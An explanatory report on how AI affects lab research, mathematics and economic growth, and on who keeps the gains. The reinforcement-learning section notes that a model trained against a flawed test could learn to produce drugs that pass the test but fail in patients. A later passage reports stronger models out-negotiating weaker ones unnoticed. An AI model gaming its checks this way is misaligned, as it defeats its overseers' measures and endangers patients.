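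The target was a standard protein that glows, so a machine could measure the yield from its brightness. The language model had a clear number to improve, based on thousands of small tests run in parallel, and it did well. Few wet-laboratory tasks are as easy to verify. But the result covers only one protein, and the recipe may not work as well for commercial proteins.

### Can a chatbot replace laboratory experience?

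Most laboratories don't have robots, so a person has to carry out a language model's advice. The best evidence on how well this works comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They ran the trial to learn whether chatbots could give untrained people dangerous skills, but it also measures how far a language model can make up for missing experience.

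In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could search the internet, but only one could also use language models. Everyone attempted the same series of tasks in a real laboratory. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which stopped them from choosing a favourable measure afterwards.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
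|---|---|---|
| Completed the core set of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62 times, is compatible with a small harm or a large benefit.

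About nine people finished the core set, too few for the trial to detect anything but a very large effect. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement only if the share who finish rises from 6.6 to about 22 per cent. If the model had doubled people's chances of finishing, the trial would probably not have detected it.

The models in the trial are also more than a year out of date. In mid-2025, the best systems had not yet solved a famous open problem, and by late 2026 they had solved several. Newer models may give better instructions, detect mistakes in photographs or predict when a beginner is about to misread a step. They may also make little difference if what beginners lack is steady hands and practice. Only repeating the trial with current models would settle the question. Investors would still learn little from it about experts,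 who can already do the manual work and might benefit more from better ideas.

### How models learn from answers they can check

When answers are easy to check, companies use the checks to train models as well as to test their answers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and a checker marks each one. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts yield about ten successes to learn from. With enough training it might succeed once in 100, and it can then be trained on harder problems.

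For a proof or a program, the checker is a computer and never gets tired. For a biological idea, it is an experiment. Let *a* be the cost of an attempt, *c* the cost of checking it and *p* the chance that it succeeds. The average cost of one confirmed success is then

(*a* + *c*) / *p*

The table assumes that a model's attempt costs $20 and succeeds one time in 100. The costs of checking are illustrative.

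| Type of check | Cost per success | If the model becomes ten times cheaper | If it succeeds twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, $1 | $2,100 | $300 | $1,050 |
| Test in cells, $2,000 | $202,000 | $200,200 | $101,000 |
| Animal study, $50,000 | about $5.0m | about $5.0m | about $2.5m |

Cheaper models greatly reduce the cost of finding proofs but barely change the cost of experiments. Better judgement about what to try helps both equally. If skill learned on proofs and programs carries over to choosing experiments, language models could be very valuable in a laboratory even though they can't make experiments run faster.

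Experiments also give wrong results at times. Suppose a model proposes 10,000 ideas, ten of which are right, and an experiment passes 90 per cent of right ideas and 5 per cent of wrong ones. About nine right ideas and 500 wrong ones pass. If the model is rewarded for each idea that passes, fewer than one reward in fifty goes to a right idea, so it would learn mostly from false positives.

If the errors are random, repeating the tests fixes this. Retesting the ideas that passed, and then testing the survivors again, leaves about seven right ideas and one wrong one, and adds only about 5 per cent more tests. Repetition does not help if the test makes the same error every time. A drug that works in a dish because the dish lacks an immune system will pass every time, and so would the A-Lab's misread X-ray patterns. The model would then get better at producing drugs that pass the test but fail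 in patients.

Researchers disagree about how far AI's mathematical skill will carry over to other fields. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and imagines models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

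The laboratory evidence so far fits Yudkowsky's view if the emphasis is on "definitely". GPT-5 did well where a machine could measure a protein's brightness, and Kosmos did worst where it had to interpret. Some companies are trying to widen the range of things that AI can definitely test. Periodic Labs, a start-up founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, raised $300 million in 2025 to build automated laboratories whose results would serve as training rewards. Simulators can also provide training rewards, and they were good enough to train the controllers that hold fusion plasmas. But nobody has a simulator of the human body accurate enough to train on.

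### What have the proofs earned?

Very little money has come directly from the proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each Millennium problem, but according to Huxiu it pays only after a proof has been formally published, publicly scrutinized for at least two years and generally accepted. Anthropic's current sales bring in $1 million about every eight minutes. According to Williams's newsletter, OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem, so the prize would not cover the cost. OpenAI also plans to pay for workshops and conferences to help mathematicians understand the results.

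The theorems do not yet save anyone much money either. The new 3SUM exponent is lower by 0.0008. For a list of a billion numbers, *n*^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the new algorithm saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, and its extra bookkeeping would almost certainly outweigh that saving. The number of steps would halve only for a list of about 10^376 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe. The result matters because researchers can now look for larger improvements that they had believed impossible.

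The Riemann hypothesis has the opposite limitation, because most mathematicians already believed it and engineers had found ways to manage without a proof. Banks and websites, for example, need large prime numbers for encryption. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a test for primes that was certain to be right if a generalised form of the hypothesis was true, and the new proof covers that form. For a typical encryption prime, the guaranteed version needs about a million rounds. Software normally uses a random version with perhaps 40 rounds, whose chance of error is already below one in a trillion trillion, so nobody will pay for 25,000 times as much computing to remove it.

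Aaronson wrote that one AI proof about quantum computing would not change how anyone builds quantum computers (Aaronson (2026), *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). Engineers may wait years for uses of the Navier–Stokes proof, if any come at all, according to Kovac (*What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*). Mathematicians told Brumfiel that the solution had taught them little (Brumfiel (2026), *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*).

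Pure mathematics has sometimes become commercially useful long after it was developed. Number theory had almost no commercial use until the 1970s, when it became the basis of much modern encryption. The people who proved the underlying theorems earned almost nothing from them, because nobody can patent a theorem and anyone can use it once it is public.

AI companies also have little time to exploit a result before a rival matches it. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that settled VP versus VNP, a famous question about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later that day, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

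Verified software has better commercial prospects. Amazon already uses Lean to check Cedar, the language its customers use to write rules about who can see their data. Makers of medical devices, aircraft and payment systems have reason to pay for code that provably can't fail in certain ways. The 123 libraries are open source, so their users get the benefit free, but a company could charge for verifying private code.

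For now, the ability that produced the proofs earns money mainly through the coding tools that businesses already buy. The proofs are also publicity for those tools. Anthropic made its stock market debut on 19 November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), and Alpöge announced his proof the next day. He has denied any commercial motive.

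## How large could the gains be, and who would keep them?

Forecasts of what AI will add to US output range from about 1 per cent over ten years to 32 per cent by 2030. Companies that introduced earlier innovations kept only a small share of the gains, so AI could greatly benefit the economy and still disappoint its investors.

### A formula with four numbers

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) contains the best-known low forecast. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, used Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the economy's total factor productivity rises by those tasks' share of total spending multiplied by the average percentage saving. For example, if bookkeeping accounts for 5 per cent of spending and new software cuts its cost by a fifth, total factor productivity rises by 1 per cent.

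For AI the formula has four parts:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI could do × share of those worth giving to AI × saving in labour cost × labour's share of the cost

According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Acemoglu's numbers are 20 per cent, 23 per cent, 27 per cent and 53.5 per cent:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

Acemoglu forecasts that AI will raise productivity by 0.66 per cent over ten years. He thinks even this may be too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports his forecast that GDP will rise by 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the same period. GDP would rise more than productivity because companies would also invest more. US GDP has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1947, so ten years of AI would add only four to six months of ordinary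 growth.

Some of his inputs are already old. The 23 per cent comes from a study of AI that reads images, and the 27 per cent from early trials of chatbots. AI has become much cheaper since then, so companies should find it worth using on more tasks. But if that share rose from 23 to 50 per cent and the other numbers stayed the same, the gain would be only 1.4 per cent.

### The same formula, a gain ten times as large

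Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into this formula in 2024 and got 6.8 per cent over ten years. None of their numbers is more than three times Acemoglu's, but the formula multiplies them together, so the differences compound.

The Anthropic Institute, the research body of the AI company Anthropic, published a wider set of scenarios in September 2026. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller model that also covers wages, unemployment and research, but a simple version of it has the same four parts.

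| Forecast | Tasks AI could do | Share of those done with AI | Saving per task | Labour share | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.7% by 2030 |
| Korinek, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.1% by 2030 |
| Korinek, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 13.4% by 2030 |

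Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, so a saving of 0.80 means that a task's cost falls by 55 per cent. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all tasks that people do with AI. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, puts this share at 4 per cent, 12 per cent and nearly a third in the three scenarios.

Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, thinks today's models could raise annual growth in output per worker by 1.8 percentage points, more than Acemoglu estimates. McCrory's figure is based on how long people's tasks take with and without Claude, according to 赵 (2026) in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*. *AI Economics* (2026) attributes the whole gap between the two estimates to the assumed gain per task.

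Acemoglu's figure for that gain rests on controlled experiments, which are better evidence but used older models. People bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, so the time they save probably overstates what AI would save on the average task. Estimates of time saved can also be badly wrong. METR found that programmers who thought AI had sped them up had slowed down.

### How the forecasts compare with the internet era

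Official forecasts are close to Acemoglu's. According to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. The paper also estimates that if AI added another 0.5 points a year, GDP would be about 5 per cent higher after ten years and 16 per cent higher after thirty.

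In 2023 Goldman Sachs's economists forecast that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Moneywise notes that a decade at that rate would match the IT boom of the late 1990s. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used the bottom of Goldman's range, about 0.3 points a year.

The table shows the extra output these forecasts imply. The figure for Aghion and Bunel is their productivity gain divided by labour's share of income, the usual way to allow for the extra investment that follows.

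| Forecast or period | Extra output | Years | Average points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | about 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| Acemoglu | 1.1–1.6% | 10 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Korinek, modest | 1.6% | 6 | 0.3 |
| Dynan, 0.5 points above CBO | about 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Aghion and Bunel | about 11% | 10 | 1.1 |
| Korinek, substantial | 8.3% | 6 | 1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | about 16% | 10 | 1.5 |
| McCrory | about 20% | 10 | 1.8 |
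| Korinek, extreme | 32% | 6 | 4.6 |
| **US productivity surge, 1995–2003** | about 12% | 8 | 1.5 |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* likens its modest scenario to the internet and ranks its substantial scenario above both the internet and the railroad. Yet the surge of 1995 to 2003 was slightly faster than the substantial scenario. Both comparisons can be right, because most of that surge came from chips, computers and reorganised businesses rather than the internet itself. Someone who says AI will be "as big as the internet" might therefore mean either 0.3 or 1.5 points a year.

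The data can't yet show which forecast is right. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve find that AI's effect on US productivity growth appears small so far. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI. But in the model by Korinek and colleagues, almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so even the extreme scenario would look much like this in 2026.

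### New products and faster research

The formula weights each task by what the economy spends on it today, so a service that nobody sells yet has a weight of zero. An economist applying it to the internet in 1995 would have counted savings on postage and mail-order catalogues, but nothing for web search.

A Stanford estimate based on surveys puts American users' consumer surplus from generative AI at $183 billion a year, or about 0.6 per cent of US GDP. That is nearly as large as the productivity gain Acemoglu expects from ten years of AI. Most of this surplus will never appear in GDP, because it is value that users receive beyond what they pay.

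Acemoglu's omission of gains from better research is more disputed. He leaves them out because they may not arrive within ten years. Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), objects that if many of the gains come in years ten to fifteen, Acemoglu's paper is misleading even if it is literally correct. Drug development takes about that long, so a ten-year window excludes much of what AI's supporters hope for.

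Korinek and colleagues include research in their model and were surprised by how little it adds. Faster research raises output per worker by well under 1 per cent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. AI supplies more thinking, but research still has to wait for physical work such as experiments. In their model, a one-time increase in research effort also raises the level of knowledge without permanently raising its growth rate, so the benefit builds up over decades.

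They think this is probably a lower bound. The model leaves out some of the feedback in which better AI speeds up research, which in turn improves AI. It also excludes advances in robotics, which might relieve the physical bottleneck. However, they assume that tasks are somewhat easier to substitute for one another than in Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model, and harder substitution would reduce the gains.

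### How quickly will institutions change?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving fast. But they think its effect on the economy will be slow because it depends on how quickly people and organisations change. They give no growth forecast. In the formula, their argument mostly concerns the share of suitable tasks that companies actually give to AI. If that share were 20 per cent instead of 40 in Korinek's substantial scenario, the productivity gain would halve.

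Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some optimists say superintelligent AI will quickly cure nearly every disease, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are a bottleneck, but they ask what prevents companies from testing more drugs in simulation and how regulators could work differently. If the bottleneck can be eased, changing trial rules might do more for the returns to medical AI than another generation of models would.

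They also doubt that AI can yet run research by itself. In their open-ended tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. Unlike a proof, a paper has no automatic check for whether it is worth publishing.

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that adoption lags invention by decades in fields where safety is critical. Consumer chatbots have spread much faster, but an error matters more to a hospital or a power station than to someone asking for a recipe.

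### What innovators kept in the past

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Customers received nearly all the rest, mostly through lower prices.

Nordhaus could not observe the profit on each invention, so he used totals for US business. An innovator that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep part of the saving as extra profit until rivals copy the idea and push the price down. He estimated from how prices and profits had moved with productivity that innovators at first kept about 7 per cent of the saving. He judged that this extra profit then shrank by about 20 per cent a year.

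Suppose an invention saves society $100 a year for ever. The innovator earns $7 in the first year, and copying cuts that profit by 20 per cent a year. At a 10 per cent cost of capital, the profits are worth 7 / (0.10 + 0.20), or about $23 today, and the whole saving is worth 100 / 0.10, or $1,000. The innovator keeps 2.3 per cent, close to Nordhaus's figure. Most of the loss comes from the low starting share of 7 per cent, but copying cuts that share by a further two-thirds.

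The estimate has several weaknesses:

- It counts all productivity growth as innovation, including gains from public research and better management that no company could have charged for.
- It averages industries where patents are strong, such as drugs, with industries where they hardly matter.
- The data end in 2001, before Google and Facebook became large. Meta's advertising revenue in 2022 was about two-fifths of what Facebook alone was worth to its users in 13 countries, so Meta almost certainly kept much more than 2 per cent.
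- Nordhaus counted only profit above the normal return on capital. A company that recovers its investment and earns exactly its cost of capital keeps nothing by this measure, though its investors are satisfied.

Because of the last point, the 2.2 per cent figure is of little use in judging whether hyperscalers will recover the cost of their data centres. It is more relevant to share prices that assume large extra profits. In Brown's figures, US output in January 2030 is $33.56 trillion without AI and $36.34 trillion in the substantial scenario, a gain of $2.8 trillion a year. A 2.2 per cent share of that is $61 billion. If the rest of the world gained in proportion, the total would be about $245 billion, shared among chipmakers, cloud companies, developers and everyone else who innovates with AI.

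A 10 per cent return on OpenAI's valuation alone, which is nearly $1.4 trillion, would be nearly $140 billion a year. Its investors are therefore betting that AI companies will keep a much larger share than innovators usually have, or that the gains will be larger than in the substantial scenario.

### Workers and owners of capital

Korinek and colleagues expect owners of data centres and chips to earn above-normal returns at first, while these are scarce. In the long run companies can build more, so in standard models returns on capital fall back to normal and the whole productivity gain goes to wages. If the hyperscalers quadruple their capacity by 2028, as they plan, the period of above-normal returns would be shorter.

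Before 2030, the gains could be divided very unequally. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of US income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Using Brown's figures, workers as a group would receive $20.0 trillion (45 per cent of $44.4 trillion), compared with $20.1 trillion without AI (60 per cent of $33.6 trillion). Capital owners would get the entire gain of almost $11 trillion a year. Wages in cognitive jobs such as management, sales and office work would be 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, and other wages 34 per cent higher.

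Capital here means every kind of business asset, and AI companies own only part of it. A law firm that replaces half of its junior staff could raise its partners' profits without making its AI supplier rich. Governments might also take some of the gain. McCrory suggested a tax on tokens, comparable to a carbon tax, to discourage excessive automation. This tax would fall directly on what model developers sell.

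### Who can keep the gain in each industry?

| Industry | What protects the seller's profit | How long it might last | Likely main beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | A patent on each molecule | About 12 years of sales | The drug company, then patients |
| Driverless taxis | Permits, a safety record and a fleet | Until rival fleets arrive | Waymo now, passengers later |
| Fusion power | Costs below the market price | Until rivals build enough plants | Electricity users |
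| AI models | Having the best model | Months | Businesses that use AI |
| Data centres | Scarce chips and power | Until capacity catches up | Cloud companies now, AI users later |

A drug patent lasts twenty years from filing, and trials use up much of that time. The value of saving two years with AI therefore depends on whether the time is saved before or after the company files. If a drug would earn the same profit every year for twelve years before its patent expired, saving two years before filing would bring those profits forward by two years, making them worth 21 per cent more at a 10 per cent cost of capital. Saving two years during trials would also add two years of protected sales, which raises the gain to about 31 per cent. American law restores some of the patent time lost in trials, so the actual difference between the two cases is smaller.

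In drug development, AI has so far saved time mainly before clinical trials begin, which is worth less to the company than time saved during them. Whoever pays for the trials owns the patent and therefore keeps most of the profit.

No comparable patent protects driverless taxis. A company needs permits and a good safety record before it can carry passengers without a driver, but these requirements only delay competitors. By the earlier estimate, a Waymo car would earn almost nothing once the average fare fell to $12.

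Some of the benefit goes to people who never pay Waymo. Its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If an injury crash costs society $100,000, an illustrative figure, each car prevents about $53 of harm a day. Other road users, insurers and hospitals receive much of that benefit.

Fusion would face the most direct price competition, because electricity from a fusion plant is the same as electricity from a gas plant. If fusion plants became cheap enough to cover their construction costs at 6.1 cents a kilowatt-hour while the market price was 8 cents, a plant the size of Commonwealth Fusion's ARC would have at most $57 million a year left for staff, fuel, repairs and extra profit. As companies built more plants, the market price would fall and customers would receive most of the saving. Fusion companies might do better by selling reactors or licensing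 magnet patents.

### How long does the best model stay the best?

Model developers compete with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Any cloud company can offer such a model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of the computing. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

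If every customer switched as soon as an open model caught up, a developer with a three-month lead would have one quarter to recover the cost of each model. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $17 billion in that time. After computing costs, it would have about $7 billion left for research, staff and everything else.

Customers don't all switch, because a slightly better model can be worth a much higher price. Suppose a closed model completes a task 90 per cent of the time for $9, and an open one completes it 80 per cent of the time for $3. If success is worth $100, the average gain is $81 with the closed model and $77 with the open one. If success is worth $20, the gains are $9 and $13, so the open model is better. With these numbers, the closed model is the better choice for any task worth more than $60. Developers of closed models can therefore keep high prices for difficult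 work such as programming even if they lose simple office tasks. But if the open model's success rate rises to 85 per cent, the threshold doubles to $120.

Competition between customers may also help the leading developers. McCrory said that when Anthropic's stronger models negotiated with weaker ones, the stronger models consistently got better terms, and people didn't notice. A company might pay for the best model just because its suppliers have it. This spending would be profitable for the developer, but it would mostly move money between companies and add little to output.

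Cheap open models do less harm to data-centre owners, because the models still need computers. They might increase demand for computing if lower prices led people to use AI much more. Chipmakers have earned the most reliable profits so far, since data-centre owners pay for chips before earning anything from them. Wang and Chen report that NVIDIA's data-centre revenue was $75.2 billion in one quarter of 2026, more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together earned from customers in the third quarter.

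### What is a late profit worth today?

A profit of *P* a year that starts in *T* years and continues for ever is worth

*P* / (*r* × (1 + *r*)^(*T* − 1))

today, where *r* is the cost of capital. The table applies this to a profit of $100 billion a year at 10 per cent, and compares it with the $730 billion that the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026.

| First profit arrives in | Value today of $100bn a year | Yearly profit needed to be worth $730bn |
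|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $909bn | $80bn |
| 12 years | $350bn | $208bn |
| 25 years | $102bn | $719bn |

Profits that start in two years, as they might from better coding tools, would justify somewhat more than this year's spending. The same profits would justify less than half of that spending if they started in twelve years, about when a drug project begun today might reach patients, and about a seventh if they started in twenty-five years, when fusion might supply a meaningful amount of power.

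Spending from 2025 to 2027 comes to roughly $2.3 trillion, so even the profits that start earliest in the table would cover only two-fifths of it. The table's values are also too high, because they assume the profits never end. If the profits starting in twelve years came from patents and ended after twelve years of sales, they would be worth about $239 billion instead of $350 billion.

A lower cost of capital helps distant projects most. At 8 per cent, the profits starting in twenty-five years would be worth $197 billion, nearly twice as much. Governments can justify investing in fusion more easily than companies can, partly because they may use lower rates and partly because they count the social return.

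### The sellers of AI and the companies that use it

A drug company that uses a language model pays for tokens as it uses them, years before anyone knows whether the drug works. The model developer therefore avoids the long wait and the risk of failure, but it can charge no more than the model is worth to the drug company.

Drug research is too small a market to repay the data centres by itself. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, and Sertkaya and colleagues put the average cost of each at $879 million, including failures and the cost of capital. Even if AI cut that cost by a quarter and AI companies collected the whole saving, they would earn about $11 billion a year, or about 1 per cent of the $1.06 trillion in yearly revenue that the spending up to 2027 would require by 2028. If AI also led to more successful drugs, the gain could be much larger, but drug companies would own the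 patents and use whichever model was good enough.

Zeytoon-Nejad notes that electricity's greatest economic benefits also came from higher productivity in the industries that used it, rather than from the electricity industry. A factory owner who reorganised production around electric motors could gain far more than the power company earned from the factory's bills.

AI companies can try to escape this by entering the industries themselves, as Alphabet has done with Waymo and its drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. Alphabet would keep any profit from the rides or the patents, but it would have to pay for the fleets and the trials and wait for the results. Waymo still doesn't cover its costs after seventeen years, and few model developers have a search business that could cover such losses.
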